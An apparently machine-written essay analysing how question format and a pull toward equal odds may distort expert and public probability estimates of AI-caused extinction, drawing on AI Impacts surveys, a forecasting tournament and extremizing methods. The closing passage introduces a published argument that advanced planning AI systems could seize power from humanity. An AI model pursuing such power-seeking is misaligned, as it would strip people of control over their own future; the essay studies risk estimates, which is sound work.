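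The 2023 survey also gives an upper bound on w for some of the researchers who were optimistic overall. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these, 52% gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance. This group made up about 35% of all respondents, and in the linear model each of its members had a w below 0.25.

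The default can't have created the optimistic majority. Two of the five outcomes are good and two are bad, so it adds the same amount to each side. Suppose someone's evidence supports 70% for the good outcomes together and 20% for the bad ones. With w at 0.2, the answers become 64% and 24%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 40, but the good outcomes are still rated more likely. With three bad outcomes and one good one, a strong enough default could reverse the order.

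A more recent study used five levels of severity instead of a scale from good to bad. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, two research groups at MIT asked 272 experts, including AI researchers and policy specialists, to rate 24 risks from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Even assuming cost-effective safeguards, they gave all 24 more than a 5% chance.

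A default toward equal shares would explain the lack of any very low figure. A w of 0.25 adds 5 points to the catastrophic level of every risk, whatever the evidence. But the experts may have thought each risk was that high, since $100 billion in losses is a much lower threshold than human extinction. Revising their answers over three rounds after seeing each other's reasoning could have corrected individual mistakes, but wouldn't necessarily have removed a pull they all shared.

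### Two-way answers and one half

The medians for the two-way question are far from 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who answered the general version in 2023. The median was also 5% in 2022. For the December 2024 survey, Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%.

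These answers limit w more tightly than the five-way answers do, because with two outcomes the default adds w × 50%. At least half of the researchers who answered the general question in 2023 gave 5% or less, so their w was at most 0.1, below the 0.2 in the running example. The values of w from Ding and Feldman's lacrosse and IBM questions were also below 0.1.

But even a small w matters when the answer is low. The table shows what an answer of 5% implies about the probability the evidence supports:

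| Model | Supported probability, two-way | Supported probability, five-way |
|---|---|---|
| No default | 5% | 5% |
| Linear, w = 0.05 | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Linear, w = 0.1 | 0% | 3.3% |
| Linear, w = 0.2 | Impossible | 1.3% |
| Log-odds, w = 0.2 | 2.5% | 3.4% |

A two-way answer of 5% could therefore come from someone whose evidence supports 5%, 2.5%, or close to 0%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods raises a similar concern, that people who aren't used to probabilities may say 5% when they mean something like 0.01%. In the linear model, a w of 0.1 would have this effect.

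The rise in the median from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys may reflect a fairly small shift in opinion. Answers cluster at round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering at least 10% passes one half. That share was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the version of the question, and 51% in 2024 for the three versions combined. The default was 50% in both years, so it can't explain the rise unless researchers came to rely on it more.

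### How many researchers answered exactly 50%

The means are higher than the medians because some researchers gave much higher answers. Some may have written 50% to mean "I don't know". The abstract of Grace and colleagues' paper gives the share of researchers who answered at least 10%, and Portfolio adds the share who answered at least 25% in 2024, but neither gives the share who answered exactly 50%.

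Portfolio reports that only 26% of researchers answered 25% or more, so at most 26% can have answered 50%. If all of them did, they would account for 13 points of the overall mean of 18.2%, and everyone else would have averaged about 7%. The published figures are also compatible with nobody having answered 50%, so the individual answers are needed to determine the actual share.

A fifty blip would have changed the 2023 median little. Suppose one in ten researchers had written 50% because they didn't know. Removing them would move the median to what was the 45th percentile, which AI Impacts says was also 5%. The mean would fall from 16.2% to 12.4%, so a fifty blip is a bigger concern when headlines quote the mean.

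One question in the same surveys did have a median near one half. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that an argument for an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct. According to the argument, AI systems that do nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "even chance (41–60%)". Respondents may have defaulted to equal odds, but they may also have disagreed about the argument or preferred an option that sounded neutral.

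### Knowledge, interest and the pull toward 50%

If people who know less rely more on the default of equal odds, and the evidence supports a low probability, then researchers who have thought little about AI risk should give higher answers to the two-way question. AI Impacts asked researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

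This is only weak evidence against the default. Researchers who have thought more about the subject may have become more worried as a result, or they may have thought about it more because they were worried. Either would raise their answers and could hide a stronger default among researchers who have thought about it less.

People who specialise in the risk give higher numbers still. Organisers of a 2026 summit on existential security surveyed attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in existential risk and AI safety. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. These answers are closer to 50% than those of AI researchers in general, but ignorance probably doesn't explain this. People who believe AI could cause extinction are more likely to work on preventing it and to attend such a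 summit.

Kestin and Soares put an adapted version of the general question to people at a public lecture on AI extinction risk at Harvard. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, labelled "roughly a coin flip". The default could have contributed to this, but so could several other things. These people had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The 40–60% range was also the middle of seven options, so people who tend to pick the middle of a scale would have chosen it too.

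*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the same question as the researchers. The models' answers aren't independent evidence about the risk, because models learn from human writing, including discussion of these surveys. But like the researchers' answers, they show that a two-way question doesn't have to produce answers near one half.

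### A narrower question with a higher answer

AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers one of three versions of the two-way question. The first was general, and the second added a time limit, "within the next 100 years". In the third, researchers estimated how likely human inability to control future advanced AI systems was to cause the same outcome.

In 2023 the median was 5% for both the general version and the 100-year version, but 10% for the version about control. This is odd, because the general version covers every catastrophe caused by a loss of control over AI, as well as those AI causes in other ways, such as through deliberate misuse. A consistent person would give the narrower event the same probability or a lower one.

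Random assignment makes it unlikely that the difference is due to who answered each version, but the medians exaggerate its size. According to a passage from the preprint of the 2023 results, quoted by IFLScience, between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers gave a probability "greater than" 10%, depending on the version. The abstract of the published paper instead describes the top of this range as "at least 10%". The distinction matters because 10% is such a natural answer. Only the version about control had a median of 10%, so the 51.4% must belong to it. The three groups therefore differed by at most about 10 points in the share who answered 10% or more.

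The equal-odds default doesn't explain the higher answer. All three versions are two-way questions with a default of 50%, so in the linear model the narrower event should still get the same answer or a lower one. The default could reverse the order only if researchers relied on it much more when they thought about control. Costello and Watts's account of faulty recall doesn't explain the higher answer either. Under that account, individuals may by chance rate a narrower event as more likely, but a group should not do so on average.

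One possible explanation is that naming a cause makes the event easier to imagine. A researcher who reads "future AI advances" may not think of any particular route to extinction, but "inability to control" suggests one.

Researchers may also have misread the question as asking what would happen if humans did lose control. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of losing control of AI, and a 25% chance that losing control would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment. They should answer 5%, but would answer 25% if they misread the question. Even a small group making this mistake would raise the share of answers that are above 10%. AI Impacts could test this by asking separately for the probability of losing control and for the probability of catastrophe if that happened.

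A smaller problem is that the 100-year version has the same median as the general version, although a time limit can only lower the probability. Most researchers may think nearly all of the risk falls within 100 years, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

### The same researchers in both formats

Only the three two-way versions were randomly assigned. Nearly everyone also answered the five-way question. According to AI Impacts, 97% and 95% of respondents answered some version of the two kinds of question that mention extinction. Comparing the two formats therefore compares the same people's answers to differently worded questions, not answers from randomly formed groups.

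The medians suggest that the format had no effect. In 2023, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in the five-way question, the same as in the general two-way question. Under the linear model, if the event and w are the same, the two-way answer should be w × 30 points higher than the five-way answer.

But rounding could hide a small effect. Suppose a typical researcher's evidence supports 3% and w is 0.05. The two-way answer would be 5.4% and the five-way answer 3.9%, and many people would write 5% for both. In the log-odds version, rounding could hide a larger w. If the evidence supports 2.5% and w is 0.2, the answers would be about 5% and 3.8%, and people might again round both to 5%.

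The share of researchers who answered 10% or more gives a different result. In 2023, it was 38% for "extremely bad" in the five-way question, compared with 41% to 51% for the two-way versions. The default predicts a difference in this direction, but changes from year to year can be just as large. In 2022, the share for the same five-way question was 48%. Some of the fall may reflect the addition of four publication venues in 2023, although Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among researchers from the old and new venues.

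The five-way question also assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, while the two-way question includes the possibility that it never will. This should make the five-way answer higher, which would hide some of the effect of the default.

The descriptions of the bad outcome differ too. A researcher might count a lasting global dictatorship as "extremely bad" without considering it the disempowerment of the human species. Another might expect humans to lose power permanently to AI systems that treat them well, and not consider that extremely bad. It isn't clear which description covers more futures.

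Researchers also saw the five-way question before the two-way question, which came at the end of the survey. Some may have remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, the kind of carryover that Prava and colleagues studied. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the default is absent or just hidden.

### Dates and scenarios

The probabilities AI researchers give can depend heavily on how someone asks for them, even if the default isn't the reason. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such effects among the main limitations of expert surveys. In the 2016 survey, small changes in wording shifted researchers' forecasts of when AI would reach human level. Aird gave the same warning about that survey in his 2020 database of published existential risk estimates.

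The AI Impacts surveys provide the clearest example. Grace and colleagues randomly split the researchers in half. They asked one half for the probability that AI would reach a milestone within a given period, usually 10, 20 or 50 years, and the other half for the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 34 years, while the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17.

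The equal-odds default explains this gap poorly. If researchers treat each year as a two-way question, the default leaves an answer of 50% unchanged, so the year at which the probability reaches 50% shouldn't move. If they instead split the probability equally among the four periods the three years mark out, it reaches 50% at 20 years. The default could then raise the second group's 17 years to 20 at most, not 34.

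The wording of the milestone had an even larger effect. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of automation was 2116 when they were asked about every occupation and 2047 when they were asked about every task. Researchers asked about occupations had also just considered specific jobs, including one they thought would be among the last that machines could do. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the difference, but it shows how much AI researchers' answers can depend on how they are questioned.

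The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about three scenarios for 2030: slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The default is therefore about 33% for each. The average expert gave the rapid scenario 23%. This is below an equal share, but it only weakly limits how much the default could have influenced the answers, since the average w in the linear model could be as high as 0.69.

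To get the 23%, the institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario best matched reality. Its report first presented the answer as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected this after criticism. The two figures can differ greatly. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress a probability of zero.

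The panel's experts also estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These problems are famous unsolved questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave only 30%. A pull toward 50% would have brought these groups closer together, so the experts may have disagreed more than their answers suggest.

### Agreement is not a probability

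For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1, "strongly disagree", to 5, "strongly agree". Field did not ask them for a probability of AI catastrophe, although "P(doom)" in the title is the common shorthand for it.

The average rating for "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" was 3.13, close to the middle of the scale. Much of this comes from disagreement between groups rather than a default to equal odds. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A rating of 3 also doesn't mean a 50% chance of catastrophe, since someone can think the chance is 1% and still be unsure whether other people overstate it.

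Field found that people who knew less about AI safety concepts tended to be less concerned. A default to equal odds would predict the opposite if the evidence supports a low probability and people with less knowledge rely on the default more. But concern isn't a probability estimate, and people who are already worried have more reason to learn the concepts. Surveys about policy don't measure probability estimates either. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but someone could hold that view whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 50%.

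### What a direct test would need

None of these surveys randomly assigned AI researchers to different partitions of the same event. AI Impacts came closest. It used both formats and assigns many of its questions at random, but it gave nearly everyone both formats. The evidence for partition dependence therefore comes from other groups.

A direct test would need only a small change to the survey. AI Impacts could ask half of the researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The other half would divide 100% among five outcomes, with the worst one described in the same words. Both groups would answer under the same assumptions about future AI and before any other mention of extinction.

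The existing surveys are large enough to detect a moderate effect. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given w at the usual 5% significance level, the survey would need roughly this many researchers in each half:

| Weight on the default | Expected gap between the formats | Researchers needed in each half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 points | 270 |
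| 0.1 | 3 points | 1,090 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 points | 4,360 |

In 2024, 1,489 researchers answered one of the two-way versions. If they had been split into two equal groups, comparing the groups could have detected an average w of about 0.12 or more. A w of 0.05 would probably have gone undetected, even though it could account for nearly half of a two-way answer of 5%.

Even then, the longer list might have caused a gap by reminding researchers of futures they had overlooked. AI Impacts already tests its questions by asking people to talk through their answers. Doing this with both formats would help show which outcomes researchers had in mind before choosing a number, and whether anyone given the two-way question started from 50%.

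## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its public survey

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and related subjects. They could earn money for good answers and had months to revise them, whereas most people who answer a survey question about extinction see it only once.

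Of these participants, 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some accounts, including one the institute co-wrote, reverse the two counts, but the published data contain 88 superforecasters' answers about AI extinction, so there must have been more than 80 superforecasters.

The tournament had four stages, in which participants made forecasts, gave reasons, and revised their forecasts and reasons in teams. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out, so the experts who stayed may not be typical. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI risk.

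The two groups had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

### Scoring forecasts decades early

Organisers can't pay people in 2022 for accurate forecasts about 2100, because nobody can check them yet. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The scores are available as soon as both teams have answered. If the teams can't collude, a forecaster's best strategy should be to think hard about the question, because the other team will be doing the same. The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run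 questions and also offered prizes for good explanations.

This method can't detect an error that everyone shares. Suppose every forecaster answers 11.6%, as in the running example, although the evidence supports 2%. Someone who predicts that the other team's median will be 11.6% gets a perfect score, while someone who predicts 2% loses points even though 2% is the better estimate of the catastrophe's probability.

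Participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities of extinction. They may have been less prone to default to equal odds, if the evidence supports a low probability. But low answers were common in the tournament, so people who gave them could have scored well just by assuming that others thought as they did. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range AI forecasts, which fits the second explanation.

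### What experts and superforecasters answered

For the extinction questions, the institute defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The median probabilities that AI would cause it were:

| AI extinction by | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

Higher figures sometimes circulate. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, at one point gives 6% and 1% as the AI figures for 2100, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause.

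In the linear model, low answers again limit w. It can be at most 0.06 for an answer of 3% and 0.0076 for an answer of 0.38%. For 2030, at least half of the AI experts gave 0.02% or less, so their w can be at most 0.0004. The default could have added several percentage points to these experts' forecasts for 2100 only if they relied on it far more for 2100 than for 2030, perhaps because they were less sure about the later date.

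The log-odds version allows a larger weight on the default. With w at 0.2, the experts' 3% would correspond to a supported probability of 1.3%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.1%.

The default might explain why the experts gave higher answers than the superforecasters. If both groups had the same evidence and the superforecasters' medians matched it exactly, the log-odds version would need a w of 0.38 for 2030, 0.45 for 2050 and 0.38 for 2100 to produce the experts' medians. A single weight of about 0.4 therefore comes close to fitting all three dates. But experts who believed the risk was higher could have given the same numbers. The explanation also requires people who know more about AI to rely more on the default, whereas Fox and Clemen found that people with more knowledge rely on it less. Superforecasters do have more practice with probabilities, though, which could reduce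 their reliance on the default.

The examples participants saw may also have influenced their answers. The institute's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The experts' median of 3% is close to that, and some experts may have been reluctant to stray far from 5%. The superforecasters saw the same list and gave a median of 0.38%, so the list alone can't have determined the answers.

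### The public's answers in two formats

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, first asking for percentages. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it showed them ten example probabilities and asked them to give the chance of extinction as "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

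| Group and format | Median, extinction from any cause by 2100 | Median, AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| College graduates, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% |

(The experts' 6% is the median for experts in all fields, and the 3% is for AI experts.)

When the survey asked for answers as "1 in X" instead of percentages, the public's median fell by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for AI extinction. The public's percentage answers were between those of the superforecasters and the experts, but its "1 in X" answer for AI was more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters' answer.

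This isn't partition dependence, because the question has the same two outcomes in both formats: extinction happens or it doesn't. The default is therefore an even chance in both, whether people write it as 50% or as 1 in 2. The linear model predicts the same answer in each format unless the format changes w or the evidence people consider.

The format might well change w. If people's evidence supported a probability of 1 in 30 million, a w of just 0.04 would turn it into 2%. On this reading, the percentage format adds a small pull toward equal odds that outweighs a tiny probability, and the "1 in X" format removes it. The log-odds version would need a w of about 0.77 to produce the same change. But the medians are equally consistent with the "1 in X" format having pushed answers far below what people's evidence supported.

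The survey can't separate the effect of the "1 in X" scale from the effect of the list of examples, because the examples came with the "1 in X" questions but not with the percentage questions. The "1 in X" questions also came later, so some people may have reconsidered their first answer. Any of these changes could have produced most of the drop.

### Why "1 in X" answers may be too low

Respondents may have used the examples as reference points. Someone who thinks extinction is less likely than a random newborn becoming president would give a probability below the "1 in 10 million" listed for that example. The median answer for AI extinction was not far below it, at a third of that probability. If the list had ended at 1 in 1,000, the same person might have written 1 in 5,000.

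The scale also makes small probabilities more likely answers. Every X above 100 means a chance below 1%, and X has no upper limit. If someone has no idea and picks a whole number between 1 and 1 million at random, their answer will typically be around 1 in 500,000, while a random pick from a percentage scale averages 50%. So a person who would have answered 50% on a percentage scale, adding to the fifty blip, could give a tiny probability in the new format without knowing any more.

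*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that readers generally see a risk as smaller when it is written as a percentage than when it is written as a frequency such as "1 in 20 people". If "1 in 1,000" sounds more alarming than 0.1%, someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may choose a larger X in "1 in X" to make it sound unlikely enough. But that research is about reading probabilities, and people may not behave the same way when they produce them.

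The public's median answer of 1 in 30 million also requires great confidence. Suppose someone sees a 1% chance that AI will become able to kill everyone this century, and a 1% chance that it would then do so. That person should answer 1 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times higher than the median. Few members of the public can have good grounds for an answer below 1 in 10,000.

The percentage format has the opposite problem. 1 in 30 million is 0.0000033%, a number few people have reason to write in daily life. People mostly see percentages in forecasts of events like elections, where the chances are moderate, and they may treat 1% as the lowest sensible answer. If so, the public's 2% was near the bottom of the range respondents had in mind.

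### A cleaner test

In the comments under the institute's announcement, one commenter argued that some people want to say "possible, but extremely unlikely", and that the format determines which number they use. Another expected the examples to matter more than the scale. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities.

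The institute's later data lend some support to this, since the educated public did much worse than tournament participants on questions that have since resolved. But a smaller effect could still be very large. The first commenter imagined that "1 in X" might lower superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and experts' answers by a factor of 10,000. Those factors would change the medians for AI extinction to about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 for experts, almost eliminating the disagreement between the two groups.

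The proposed test was to swap the examples. Some people would answer in percentages after seeing the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. Others would answer "1 in X" after seeing more common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). The table shows how these versions relate to the ones the institute has already used:

| | No examples | Rare events | Common events |
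|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | First survey | Proposed | Not yet proposed |
| "1 in X" | Not yet proposed | Follow-up survey | Proposed |

Comparing only the two proposed versions would repeat the original problem, since they differ in both scale and examples. A researcher should instead assign people at random to all six, so that comparing rows shows the effect of the scale and comparing columns shows the effect of the examples. For instance, if percentages with rare examples also gave a median near 1 in a million, the examples would be the main cause.

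Measuring the equal-odds default would also require a version with a longer list of outcomes on each scale.

Progress on eliciting very small probabilities has been slow. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommended giving participants practice with probabilities below 1% and response options fine enough to express them. Two years after it, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." After the first questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which still listed methods for improving such forecasts as forthcoming work.

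Research on geopolitical forecasts suggests that fine distinctions in probability are worth recording. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasts become less accurate when people must use words or a scale with too few categories. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. People answering on a scale that starts at 1% may therefore be unable to express some of what they know. But researchers could check those geopolitical forecasts against events, while nobody can yet check whether someone who answers 0.001% for AI extinction knows more than someone who answers 0.1%.

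### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The institute followed the tournament with a smaller project for people who strongly disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 "concerned" and 11 "sceptical" participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and debating. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

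The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as either human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below 1 million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

| Median forecast | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

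The debate accounted for little of the small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started giving AI risk more attention after GPT-4's release.

Everyone answered the same two-way question, yet the final medians differ by a factor of about 170. The format alone could explain this gap only if the groups responded to it very differently. If both groups had evidence for 0.12%, the concerned group would need a w of 0.4 in the linear model, or 0.79 in the log-odds version, to answer 20%. That would be a surprisingly strong pull toward equal odds in people who had chosen to work on the subject and had just spent weeks examining their reasons.

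The participants' own reasons explain the gap better. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long chains of theoretical argument. Members of the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

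The sceptics and the concerned group also agreed more than their forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

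The format may still have shifted both groups' answers. For example, if everyone's log-odds were 20% closer to zero than their evidence supported, the medians without that shift would be 15% and 0.02% instead of 20% and 0.12%. The two groups would then be further apart in log-odds than their reported answers suggest.

The project also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. The medians were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as evidence that the groups disagree largely about timing and about which harms to count. The equal-odds default could also help explain the sceptics' high figure. The total combined several mutually exclusive outcomes, including intentional extinction, unintentional extinction, extinction through misuse, the loss of half the population and a collapse in wellbeing. If five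 of ten listed outcomes were bad, a w of 0.2 would contribute 10 percentage points to their total regardless of the evidence.

Rosenberg and colleagues didn't vary the list, so this is only an illustration. Giving half of the sceptics a list with five bad outcomes and fifteen others would help isolate the effect, because the default would add only 5 points instead of 10. Asking them for the combined probability in a single two-way question wouldn't isolate it, because the default would still add 10 points.

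Several sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high. One said, "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". This supports the commenter's point that people can give the same number but have different attitudes, though it doesn't show that the sceptics' numbers were wrong.

### Testing the pull on resolved AI questions

Nobody can score the extinction forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025, including several about AI. If forecasters had stayed too close to one half on these questions, moving their answers away from it should have made them more accurate, but it made the answers about AI progress less accurate.

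| AI result | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. We can score a forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3%, so their score is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.955.

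| Forecast | Squared error with gold | Squared error without gold |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Even odds, 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Someone who knew nothing about AI and always answered 50% would have had a lower average squared error across all four results (0.25) than the superforecasters (0.82) or the experts (0.58).

The table contains only things that happened, so any forecast below 50% looks too low. It therefore isn't evidence that the forecasters should have moved toward one half. Someone who correctly gives each side of a die a 1/6 chance will also score worse than someone who always says 50%, if we score only the side that comes up.

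Participants in the Olympiad forecast predicted the year of the first gold medal rather than answering a yes/no question about 2025. Their probabilities of 2.3% and 8.6% come from how they spread their expectations over many possible years. The default for such a question depends on which years or periods people had in mind, and isn't 50%.

A fair test has to include events that didn't happen. Suppose each group had given its Olympiad probability to other events, none of which occurred. After three such events, both groups would have a lower total error, counting the Olympiad, than someone who always answered 50%. After 18, the superforecasters, at 2.3%, would have a lower total error than the experts, at 8.6%. One surprising event can therefore dominate a short record of forecasts.

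The tournament included many unlikely events that never occurred. The institute gives this as one reason individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. On those questions, moving toward one half would have made forecasts less accurate. A forecast of 1% for an event that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0001. With a w of 0.2 in the linear model, the 1% becomes 10.8% and the error rises to about 0.012, more than 100 times as large.

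Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, reports that the AI forecasts on its site, taken together, clearly outperformed simple baselines. It was responding to a claim that its users had done little better than chance on yes/no questions about AI. Metaculus says that claim depends on a small subset of the questions. Metaculus was assessing its own product, but counting every resolved question is the right approach. If the forecasts had been near chance, replacing them all with 50% would barely have reduced their accuracy.

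We also can't tell from the resolved questions whether to trust the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well overall, and that short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. Because superforecasters underestimated AI progress, they have reason to reconsider how soon powerful AI will arrive, but that underestimate doesn't directly measure the error in their extinction estimates.

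### Extremizing

Analysts sometimes correct group forecasts by moving them away from one half, which they call extremizing. Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, say that group forecasts of yes/no events are often too cautious and that extremizing can improve them in many settings. A common formula is:

extremized probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

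Here p is the group's forecast, and a is a number above 1 that sets the strength of the correction. The formula raises the odds to the power a. When a is 2, a forecast of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, becomes odds of 1 to 16, or 5.9%. A forecast of 50% doesn't change. When a is 1.25, the formula exactly reverses a log-odds default with a w of 0.2.

*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes one reason forecasts may need recalibration. When the true probability is near 0%, a forecast can be much too high but only slightly too low, so errors tend to move answers toward the middle.

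Another reason is that each forecaster may know only part of what the group knows. Suppose three people start from even odds, and each has a different clue that makes an event twice as likely as not. Each answers 67%, so the group's average is also 67%. Someone who knew all three clues would multiply the odds to get 8 to 1, or 89%, and extremizing with a = 3 gives the same answer. But if all three had seen the same clue, 67% would be right, and extremizing would make the group overconfident.

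The example works because everyone started from 50%. For extinction, forecasters may start from a much lower probability, and extremizing can move the answer in the wrong direction. Suppose three people start from 1 in 1,000, and each has a different clue that triples the odds of an AI catastrophe, so each answers about 0.3%. Together, the clues multiply the odds by 27, which gives 2.6%. Extremizing with a = 3 would turn 0.3% into about 1 in 37 million, because the formula treats any answer below 50% as evidence against the event.

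An analyst also has to choose *a*, usually the value that would have worked best on past questions. The table shows the tournament's medians for AI-caused human extinction by 2100, adjusted with several values of *a*. Values below 1 move forecasts toward one half, which would be the better choice based on the AI progress results alone. Moving forecasts away from one half, with values above 1, would have improved those for unlikely events that never happened.

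| Value of a | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 5.8% |
| 1 (no change) | 3% | 0.38% |
| 1.25 | 1.3% | 0.095% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.0015% |

The superforecasters' figure changes by a factor of about 4,000 between the top and bottom rows, far more than the eightfold difference between the two groups' actual answers.

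## An AI catastrophe forecast split into six yes/no premises

A forecaster can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by listing the steps that would lead to one, giving each a probability and multiplying the probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will have taken power from humanity with disastrous results. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in using "existential catastrophe" for an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures realistically open to humanity, so it needn't involve extinction.

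Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Each of his six premises is a yes/no question, and every probability after the first assumes all the earlier premises are true.

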